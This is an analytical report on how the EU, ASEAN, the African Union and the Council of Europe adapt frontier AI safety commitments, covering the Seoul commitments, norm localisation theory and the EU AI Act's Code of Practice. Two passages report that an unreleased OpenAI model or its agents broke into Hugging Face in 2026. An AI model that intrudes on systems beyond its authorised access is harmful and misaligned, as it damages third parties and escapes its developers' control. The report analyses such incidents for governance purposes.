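# How Regional Bodies Adapt International AI Safety Norms, and Whether They Keep Their Autonomy

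## The safety commitments and the bodies that adapt them

International AI safety norms are the rules, promises and shared principles that governments and companies have written to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm. A few governments and companies write most of these norms. Other countries receive the finished texts, often through a regional body such as the European Union (EU), the Council of Europe, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the African Union. Regional bodies rarely adopt an outside text word for word. They change its terms, its legal force and the people it addresses, and sometimes its purpose.

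A regional body that rewrites an international norm can localise it, fitting it to the region's beliefs, institutions and needs while keeping its core in force. It can also dilute the norm by dropping the duty, the event that triggers it, the outside check or the consequence of a breach, so that the norm no longer requires what it once did. Distinguishing the two depends on knowing what the original norm required, and in AI safety those requirements are less firm than they appear.

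### Frontier developers and where they are

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. These companies mostly make general-purpose AI models, the EU's legal term for models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. A deployer is an organization that uses a model in a product or service, such as a hospital in Nairobi that runs its appointment line on an American model. Rules can bind both developers and deployers, but a government with no developer on its territory can usually enforce rules only against deployers.

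Nearly all frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Money explains much of this. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a 2024 projection that training a prominent model would cost a billion dollars by 2027. It also reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres and attracts the largest share of elite researchers, and that China and the United States together hold about 84 per cent of AI patents. These are rough proxies, since a data centre may contain no AI chips and a patent does not show that its holder has built a model. Still, it is plausible that leading companies attract more talent and funding, which help them to stay ahead. In Africa, by contrast, 37 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide.

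In this report, a smaller state is any state that has no frontier AI developer and whose market is too small for it to impose terms on one by itself. Most states meet this definition, including some rich ones.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

"Frontier commitments" here means the safety promises that frontier developers have made in public. The central ones are the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK and South Korea, co-hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, announced on its opening day, 21 May 2024, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered clauses.

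Under Clause I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It looks at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider the results of its own and outsiders' evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold.

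Under clause II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company mitigated it. It explains how it chose the thresholds, gives concrete examples and monitors how close its models are to reaching them. Under clause III, it also describes how it will keep risk within the thresholds, such as by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model).

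Clause IV is the most important. The company sets out in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and it continues developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation can achieve that. For example, a model reaches one of the thresholds in OpenAI's policy if it could give somebody with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. If a model reaches that threshold in tests, OpenAI has to add safeguards before release. If no safeguard worked, OpenAI could not release the model under clause IV.

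The remaining clauses support these four. Companies keep investing in their ability to carry out those four (V), and assign internal roles, responsibilities and resources (VI). They report publicly on implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They share more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments (VII). They also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework (VIII).

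This design has two built-in weaknesses. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so clause IV is only as strict as the number or description the company wrote under clause II. No institution is responsible for finding or punishing breaches.

A company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters, may advise on thresholds, test models and receive information that the public does not get. The governments of Indonesia and Ghana have no comparable role. They fall under the "external actors" of clause VIII, and a company can satisfy that clause by explaining that it involves no external actors.

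The governments' own documents from Seoul had similarly narrow support. Ten states and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Singapore as the only ASEAN member and includes no African state. A wider group of 27 countries and the EU, without China, set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the next summit in Paris, the law firm Freshfields reported. The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without any shared thresholds.

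### Who signed, and who followed through

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the total to twenty, and it had not changed by December 2025. Eleven of these companies are American and three are Chinese. The other six are Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). The list had no companies from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and even its coverage of China was incomplete because DeepSeek and Alibaba were missing.

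Each of the original sixteen signatories agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. Ten months after the deadline, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found twelve published policies among the twenty signatories. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies had published nothing of the kind: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

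The twelve policies also differ on halting conditions, which give clause IV its force. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So by the end of 2025 fewer than a third of the signatories had turned the whole Seoul promise into company policy, and one of the six rewrote its policy two months later.

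### How the promises have moved

Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. Under its if-then rules, when a model reached a given capability level, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or else pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause.

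In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. One was that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness. Some of the higher safeguards were more than any single firm could put in place alone. Underlying these reasons was a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer pauses and the rest carry on.

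The pledge bound Anthropic less than many people thought, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second, in October 2024, was more permissive, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. Under the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals adopt stronger ones or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Protection of model weights against theft by states was once a requirement for later models and is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

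Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, commits the company to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained its risks and Anthropic must catch up with their safeguards. In other cases, it "would strongly consider" pausing.

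In return, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund eventually took a fairly positive view, because they considered an honest policy better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable judgement about Anthropic's choice, but the change is still dilution by the definition given earlier, because a duty to pause became a duty to pause only in certain competitive situations. Clause IV of the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do. The preamble does let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. Nobody has the authority to decide whether the new policy still satisfies clause IV.

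On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model and limited its own employees' use of it, because the safeguards against misuse and unauthorised hacking were not ready. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could run longer if the company is not satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down and proposes legislation to that end. Anthropic therefore held a model back nine months after giving up its pledge to do so, although Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever pause even with the pledge in place. This is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes bear the cost of waiting, but it gives a regional body nothing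 to copy, because Anthropic alone decided when to wait and for how long.

OpenAI is also rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. The company announced this in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. The immediate causes were a break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and signs that another model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. In September OpenAI confirmed that classification in its post *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model to selected customers, which its framework allows if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

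Legislators outside the United States and China therefore face an awkward choice between letting AI companies set their own safety thresholds and fixing those thresholds in law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them write the thresholds themselves. A region that copies this design also accepts every later revision a company makes, within whatever limits the law sets. If it instead writes today's thresholds into its own law, it keeps them even after the companies change theirs, including any that turn out to be badly drawn. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is one attempt at a compromise.

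### Other sources of norms

Companies made the Seoul promises and governments announced them, whereas states took the lead on the older international texts. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) argues that companies and civil society may join the discussions, but states still set the agenda, negotiate the wording and decide on implementation. Only a few states take part continuously, he adds. The resulting texts are nearly always soft law, meaning guides, declarations and codes that state what should be done but carry no legal penalty.

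The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They consist of five principles for trustworthy AI, on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. Non-members, including Brazil and Egypt, have also adhered to them. The most widely copied part is probably the definition of an AI system, which the EU and the Council of Europe have used with small changes.

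All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. It has by far the widest membership of these texts and covers the widest range of subjects, including the environment, gender equality, culture and education. A small part of it deals with severe risks from frontier models. UNESCO also offers governments a readiness assessment, a structured review of a country's laws, institutions and skills.

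The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023. That October it published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code covers similar subjects to the Seoul commitments. Under the code, developers should test for risks before and after release, secure their models and report incidents. It has no equivalent of clause IV, in which companies promise to stop at a threshold they define. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' voluntary reports on how they apply the code.

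A later set of company promises, from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, deals partly with testing models in more languages.

### What a regional body can do in law

The four regional bodies start from very different powers.

| Body | Pass law that binds companies directly | Open a treaty | Issue guidance | Fine a company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union (27 states) | Yes | Can conclude treaties in its own name | Yes | Yes; for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
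| Council of Europe (46 states) | No | Yes, and non-members can join | Yes | No |
| ASEAN (11 states) | No | Yes, among its members and by consensus | Yes | No |
| African Union (55 states) | No | Yes; it binds the members that ratify | Yes | No |

A treaty binds states, so before it applies to a company, a government has to ratify it and then, in most countries, pass or amend a national law and fund its enforcement. Guidance is not binding even on states. For three of the four bodies, therefore, only a member state's own parliament and regulator can compel a developer, which is usually based on another continent.

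Neither ASEAN nor the African Union has used its powers to adopt a treaty devoted to AI. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's July 2024 continental strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument.

### Three questions to keep apart

How a norm gets rewritten, whether the rewriting weakens it, and who decides are separate questions, though discussions of regional AI rules tend to conflate them. A country might copy a strict foreign law word for word because a trade partner insisted, which would preserve the norm in full but leave the country very little say. Its neighbour might debate the same law in parliament and decide entirely for itself to weaken the norm, dropping the clause on halting development because it has no AI developers.

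These questions also need different evidence. Drafts, and the people who carried them between capitals, show how a text changed. Comparing the duty, the trigger, the outside check and the consequence in the old and new versions shows whether it was weakened. Who decides is much harder to establish because it depends on autonomy, a state's ability to set, change and enforce its own AI rules, and to refuse or replace a supplier at a bearable cost. A government can have an excellent AI law and still depend on one foreign company for the models its ministries use. Some governments try to reduce that dependence through multi-alignment, working with several rival powers at once so that none becomes indispensable. Whether this works depends on contracts, chips and prices at least as much as on the wording of any norm.

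## How a region rewrites a norm that comes from outside

Scholars of international relations studied how regions rewrite foreign norms well before AI norms existed. Much of the early work followed campaigners who promoted universal causes, such as the ban on landmines, in countries that then accepted or resisted them. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya objected that this approach treats people in the receiving countries as pupils. He described how ASEAN's diplomats and scholars reworked foreign ideas to fit what they already believed. He called this localisation and claimed that it settles most disputes over foreign norms. He tested that claim on only two cases, and in one of them ASEAN rejected most of the idea.

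### Localisation step by step

Acharya defines localisation as the active construction of foreign ideas by local actors, which brings those ideas into "significant congruence with local beliefs and practices". He took the concept from historians of early Southeast Asia. In their account, local kings sought out Hindu ideas about a universal sovereign because these ideas raised a ruler's authority. The kings kept the older belief that a ruler had an innate spiritual energy and added the imported idea to it.

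Officials usually resist an outside norm at first because they doubt that it is useful and fear that it will undermine their existing institutions. Some of them may then notice that it could strengthen those institutions. Acharya expects this when members still consider the existing order mostly legitimate but find parts of it inadequate. If they thought the whole order harmful, they might replace it outright.

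Next, somebody local has to take up the idea and explain its value to a local audience. Acharya calls such people "insider proponents", and they must not look like agents of a foreign power. It also helps if the society thinks of itself as unique, since it probably has a habit of reworking what it borrows.

The insiders then adapt the norm through grafting and pruning. Grafting attaches it to a local norm on the same subject, and pruning cuts the parts that conflict with local beliefs. This works only if a suitable local norm exists and the foreign norm can lose some parts without losing its core.

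Finally, the region builds new institutions or procedures around the rewritten norm. Acharya thinks this is more likely when borrowing the norm also brings outside recognition to some of the region's older ideas, as it did for the kings.

Localisation lies between resistance, in which the foreign norm fails and local practice stays as it was, and displacement, in which the foreign norm replaces the local one. Acharya takes two examples from the political scientists Keck and Sikkink. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve the position of women, whereas the campaign against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists regarded the practice as part of their culture. A body that localises takes on new tasks or tools but keeps its most important norms. Displacement may still follow decades later, once the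 body's members are used to the new idea.

### The security forum that ASEAN accepted

Acharya's successful case began with "common security", an idea from a 1982 commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. The idea was that rival states are safer when they reassure each other than when they arm against each other. Asian diplomats associated it with the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), where the Cold War blocs had accepted binding obligations, intrusive verification and a link between security and human rights. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders each proposed something similar for Asia and the Pacific.

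ASEAN's governments disliked the proposals. They had always avoided military cooperation as a group, their official policy was to keep outside powers out of the region, and they preferred informal understandings to legal ones. Indonesia's former foreign minister, Ali Alatas, later told Acharya, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia".

Australia's foreign minister then dropped the comparison with Europe. ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian think tanks, worked with Western scholars to recast the idea as "cooperative security". They kept the rejection of deterrence and the principle that everyone, including rivals, should be in the same forum. They cut the legal obligations and the link to domestic politics. In 1991 the network published its own proposal, which made the idea look local.

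The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included the United States, China, Russia and Japan. It had no secretariat and held its annual ministerial meetings only in ASEAN countries. Its confidence-building measures were voluntary and involved no inspections. Its planners changed "conflict resolution", which sounded too Western, to "elaboration of approaches to conflicts". ASEAN gave up its policy of excluding outside powers, but non-interference in members' domestic affairs remained its highest norm.

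### The intervention norm that ASEAN turned down

Humanitarian intervention is the idea that outsiders may act inside a state to protect its people from grave abuse. A mild version reached ASEAN during the Asian financial crisis. In July 1997 Anwar Ibrahim, then Malaysia's deputy prime minister, suggested "constructive intervention", which meant help with elections, legal reform and civil society. Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, narrowed this further in 1998. His "flexible engagement" would only let members comment openly on a neighbour's domestic problems when these spilled across borders, without coercion or sanctions.

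Even that went too far for ASEAN, so Pitsuwan dropped the term at the foreign ministers' meeting in Manila that July, and "enhanced interaction" was nominally adopted instead. ASEAN created an informal peer review of members' economies and a three-minister "Troika" for political crises, which was instructed to stay out of members' internal affairs.

Acharya explains the different outcomes by comparing the two proposals against his own conditions. Several members had lost faith in excluding outside powers, but they still believed non-interference had prevented war between them. A respected regional network had promoted cooperative security, while two politicians backed flexible engagement, and their colleagues thought they were pushing a Western agenda. Cooperative security could also build on ASEAN's existing rejection of military pacts and an Indonesian doctrine of "regional resilience",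 but ASEAN had no tradition of promoting human rights or democracy for flexible engagement to build on. The forum put ASEAN at the centre of Asian diplomacy, while its members feared that flexible engagement would antagonise China and wreck the forum they had just built.

There is fairly strong evidence against a simple version of the alternative explanation, that powerful states decided both cases. Washington at first opposed cooperative security, and Western governments wanted more pressure on Burma's military regime, so ASEAN did roughly the opposite of what its strongest partners preferred.

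Regime survival is harder to rule out as an explanation. Authoritarian governments had good reason to fear comment on their domestic affairs, but a security forum without human rights rules did not threaten them. Acharya replies that ASEAN had already built the protection of such governments into the non-interference norm. He thereby concedes much of the objection, because governments would then behave the same way whether they believed in the norm or acted from self-interest. His better evidence is that Thailand and the Philippines, the more democratic members, stayed with the consensus after losing the argument.

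These cases are also an imperfect guide to judging AI rules, because Acharya measures success by how much ASEAN changed, not by how much of common security survived. The forum left out both the binding duties and the inspections. Someone who considered inspection the core of the European model would call that dilution. Anyone comparing two texts therefore has to say in advance what the core of the original is. For the Seoul commitments, the best candidate is clause IV, the promise to halt.

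### Subsidiarity

Weaker states sometimes write their own rules because they distrust the ones on offer. In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), Acharya calls this norm subsidiarity. Local actors create rules to "preserve their autonomy from dominance, neglect, violation, or abuse" by more powerful actors. Unlike localisation, which changes arrangements at home, subsidiarity aims to limit what outsiders can do.

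Acharya's main case is the reaction to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a defence pact that the United States led from 1954. In 1955, Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia, and a norm against joining the great powers' military alliances took hold in the region. *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (Acharya, 2005) uses a norm against collective defence to explain why Asian states never formed a regional alliance, which other scholars mostly attribute to American power and attitudes. The two processes can also reinforce each other. For example, ASEAN's later rejection of military pacts was one of the local norms that made cooperative security easy to accept.

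A rule that protects a region from outsiders may not protect its smaller members from its larger ones. *Alternate Norms*, a preprint on norms in the global South, argues that regional powers use regional organisations to create parallel norms and establish their own dominance. A small state could then end up following a large neighbour's rules instead of American or Chinese ones, with little more say than before.

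### Decoupling

A regional body can also adopt the words of a norm to gain standing while changing nothing in practice. Sociologists of organisations call this gap between formal rules and daily work "decoupling". ASEAN's Troika seems to be an example, since Acharya found that it remained "a paper instrument".

Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) studied international organisations and distinguished between recognising a liberal norm and fully adopting it. Organisations usually recognise a principle first and adopt it later, but some never get past recognition, "possibly reflecting a strategy of window-dressing", though this kind of measure does not reveal motives. Adoption was more likely where member states were committed to liberal ideals at home, and where the organisation gave power to its own officials and access to outside groups.

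The adopted text alone rarely separates localisation, subsidiarity and decoupling. A short declaration on "safe and trustworthy AI" could come from any of them. The differences should show up in the drafting record and in what members do afterwards:

| Evidence | Localisation | Subsidiarity | Decoupling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text | Keeps an identifiable part of the outside norm and ties it to a local one | Contains a new rule that limits what stronger outsiders may do | Repeats the outside wording, or only its vaguest parts |
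| The drafting | Local advocates argue about what to keep and what to cut | Drafters give an outsider's conduct or neglect as their reason | Members argue little, because they expect the text to cost nothing |
| The following years | The body gains tasks, staff, money or procedures | Members refuse deals that would break the rule | Budgets and procedures stay the same |
| A costly test | Members apply the rule to a project they want | Members keep to the rule when a powerful partner objects | Members ignore the rule or make an exception |

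The last row is the most informative but also the hardest to observe, since years may pass before following a rule requires a sacrifice. The row above it also takes time to assess. ASEAN's first AI guide and the African Union's AI strategy both date from 2024, so a lack of new procedures today could mean either decoupling or a slow start. A government that signs a text and then fails to set up an agency may have been sincere but lacked the money.

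### What happened with cyber norms

The closest earlier case in technology is the set of UN norms on how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. As with AI, a small circle wrote the norms. By 2017, only 40 of the UN's 193 member states had ever sat in the expert group. From 2019 to 2021, the UN also ran a working group that any member state could join.

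*Look south* (Poetranto, Lau and Gold, 2021) compares what Singapore, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa said in that working group with what ASEAN and the African Union were doing. ASEAN had gone further than the African Union. Its ministers agreed in 2016 to develop practical norms for the region. In 2018, when Singapore was chair, the ten members subscribed "in principle" to the UN norms, and in 2019 they agreed to set up a working-level committee on them. The African Union had not adopted the UN norms. Nine of its 55 members had joined the expert group, compared with three of ASEAN's ten.

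The paper attributes much of ASEAN's progress to Singapore, which paid for training, proposed ways to coordinate, planned a regional centre for senior officials and worked with the UN on a checklist for carrying out the norms. Singapore had its own reasons, since it is a small, highly connected banking and shipping hub that would suffer badly from a serious attack and had most to gain from rules made in forums where all states have an equal say. No African state played a comparable role. Kenya and South Africa hardly mentioned the African Union in their statements and looked for help from the UN, richer countries and international partnerships.

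This fits Acharya's condition about insider proponents quite well, but the two regions differ in many other ways. ASEAN had fewer than a fifth as many members to persuade as the African Union, and much of Africa lacked basic capacity. In 2018, only 18 African Union members had a national framework for computer emergency response teams. The study cannot separate the effect of Singapore's leadership from the effect of its money, and perhaps no study could, because Singapore led largely by spending money.

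ASEAN members also agreed less than their 2018 statement suggests. Singapore affirmed that international law applies to cyberspace, while Indonesia opposed applying existing law automatically and wanted additional norms that would gradually become binding. Because ASEAN decides by consensus, Poetranto and colleagues expected its members to focus on training and sharing good practice, and cooperation to remain "broad and shallow". They also pointed out that getting states to respect the norms would require regional monitoring and consequences for violations, both of which conflict with ASEAN's principle of non-interference.

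By the tests in the table, ASEAN was somewhere between localisation and decoupling in 2021. It had new training and a planned committee, which went beyond symbolic adoption, but the study drew mainly on public statements and did not measure whether any state behaved differently. *Global Cyber Norms Subsidiarity (UN GGE and UN OEWG) within ASEAN's Body* (Cloramidine and Wibisono, 2024) instead treats the same UN norms as a case of subsidiarity.

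The African Union wrote its own treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, which it adopted in 2014. The treaty is a weak example of subsidiarity because it mostly concerns what members must do at home, such as setting up national cybersecurity institutions, and does little to restrain powerful outsiders. By September 2021 it had eight of the fifteen ratifications it needed to come into force, and neither Kenya nor South Africa had signed. *Look south* names a lack of capacity as the main obstacle, which is a reason not to read the delay as bad faith. The case also suggests that a binding form guarantees little, since the treaty had no legal force seven years after its adoption, while ASEAN's voluntary endorsement had at least attracted a sponsor and some money.

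### Where the theory stops fitting

Acharya wrote about norms between states. The governments that rewrote common security also had to follow the result, and the same is true of the cyber norms. But frontier commitments bind companies, most of which are in the United States or China. Even if ASEAN's members localised clause IV perfectly, with trusted local advocates and a good fit with their own traditions, they would only be agreeing among themselves about when OpenAI should stop developing a model. OpenAI would have had no part in the agreement and no duty to follow it.

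Acharya acknowledges that localisation need not change the minds of the outsiders who promoted a norm. In the case he studied, some outsiders did come round, as the United States and China both joined the forum after ASEAN had reworked the idea. But joining required very little of them. Complying with a rule that might delay a product worth billions of dollars would require much more, so the precedent offers only weak encouragement. A region can more easily shift the duty to somebody within its reach, such as a deployer or a government ministry. That may be useful, but a hospital checking a model before using it is different from a developer halting training.

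A regional copy can also be compared with the original norm only if the original stays the same for long enough. The Palme commission's report did not change while ASEAN was debating it, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two years after the Seoul summit. When the original changes like this, a faithful regional copy can stop matching it even though nobody in the region has changed the copy.

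Acharya's definition also assumes that localisation is voluntary, unlike tactical adaptation, which others may partly force on a state. A government that already runs its tax office or hospitals on one foreign company's models is somewhere between the two. It may hold a real debate and appoint its own drafters, but still leave out any clause that might make the supplier withdraw. The drafting record would look like localisation and might contain no trace of the omitted clause.

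## Turning voluntary commitments into legal duties: the European Union

Unlike ASEAN, whose members could only make promises to one another, the European Union can pass laws that bind any company selling in its market, wherever it is based. A safety norm that the EU adapts into law can therefore bind companies such as OpenAI and Google directly.

A threshold in OpenAI's own policy, concerning help with making known biological weapons, illustrates how the EU turns voluntary commitments into legal duties. The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, requires the company to assess and reduce risks of that kind, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the duty.

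### Which models the law covers

Article 53 of the Act requires all developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market to document the model and inform the firms that build products on it. Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, explains.

Article 55 adds further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its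 hardware against cyberattack.

Article 51, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, estimates that between 5 and 15 companies worldwide are above the threshold.

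Crossing this threshold only makes a company subject to Article 55. A separate threshold in the company's own safety policy determines whether it must hold back a model.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What the Code requires

The Act covers all this in a few lines. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) points out that the Act lists risks loosely and does not settle which technical tests count as evidence about them. The Commission appointed independent experts to fill the gap. In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turned Article 55 into ten commitments with 32 detailed measures.

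Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 lets developers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this benefit as a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Code is worded more cautiously, stating that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework. It must address at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. For biological attacks, a lower tier might cover models that explain published laboratory methods, and a higher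 tier might cover models that measurably improve a novice's chance of producing a known agent.

In the framework, the company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

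The company then tests the model and estimates the risk. It adds a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of what the model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards. The company "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it finds the risk acceptable. If not, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

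This preserves the core of clause IV of the Seoul text and, like it, has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic had signed the Code before February 2026, when it weakened its promise to pause. Nobody could rule on whether that change broke the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office can ask Anthropic how its new policy fits the Code.

Before release, the company also writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can judge some of the raw material themselves. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them. It may deliver the full report up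 to 15 business days late if the AI Office has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith.

An exception that matters for the EU's autonomy lets developers black out parts of the Model Report if national security laws that apply to them require it. The US government could therefore limit what officials in Brussels read about the most dangerous capabilities of American companies' models.

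The Code clearly strengthens the Seoul commitment on outside evaluation. At Seoul, companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part. The Code requires independent evaluators to test a model unless it is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or the company searched properly and found nobody qualified. It gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The company must give evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and usually at least 20 business days to design and run their tests. It still chooses the evaluators but must justify its choice.

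After release, other independent researchers get free access too. If they follow basic rules, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

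After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If the Code covers a model that is still being tested, which lawyers dispute, OpenAI's first report under the Code was due by 25 July.

The four elements that separate localisation from dilution compare as follows:

| Element | Seoul commitments | AI Act and Code |
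| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Do not develop or deploy if no safeguard keeps the risk below the threshold | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| Trigger | A threshold the company chooses | A measurable tier the company chooses and justifies to the AI Office |
| Outside check | The company explains outsiders' role, if they have one | Independent tests, with two exceptions, and review by the AI Office |
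| Consequence | None in the text | Orders to correct or recall a model, and fines |

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The trigger has changed least, and critics of the Code focus on it. Companies write their own risk tiers and may describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical" without giving a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16 per cent for how it set its risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not said how likely such harm would have to be before it considered the risk too high. Two developers could therefore adopt the same definition and accept very different odds of a catastrophe.

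*Global AI Governance Overview* adds that the Code requires tiers, thresholds and indicators but gives companies too little guidance on turning them into a working system.

Companies also set their own security goals by choosing which attackers they will protect their models against. At a minimum, these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service is far more capable, and a company that expects attackers stronger than the minimum has to set a higher goal.

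A company can also rewrite its tiers later, but it must explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office. The framework must still be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means what developers of these models accept as best, so if the leading companies all loosened their policies in the same year, they could lower the standard against which the AI Office judges each of them.

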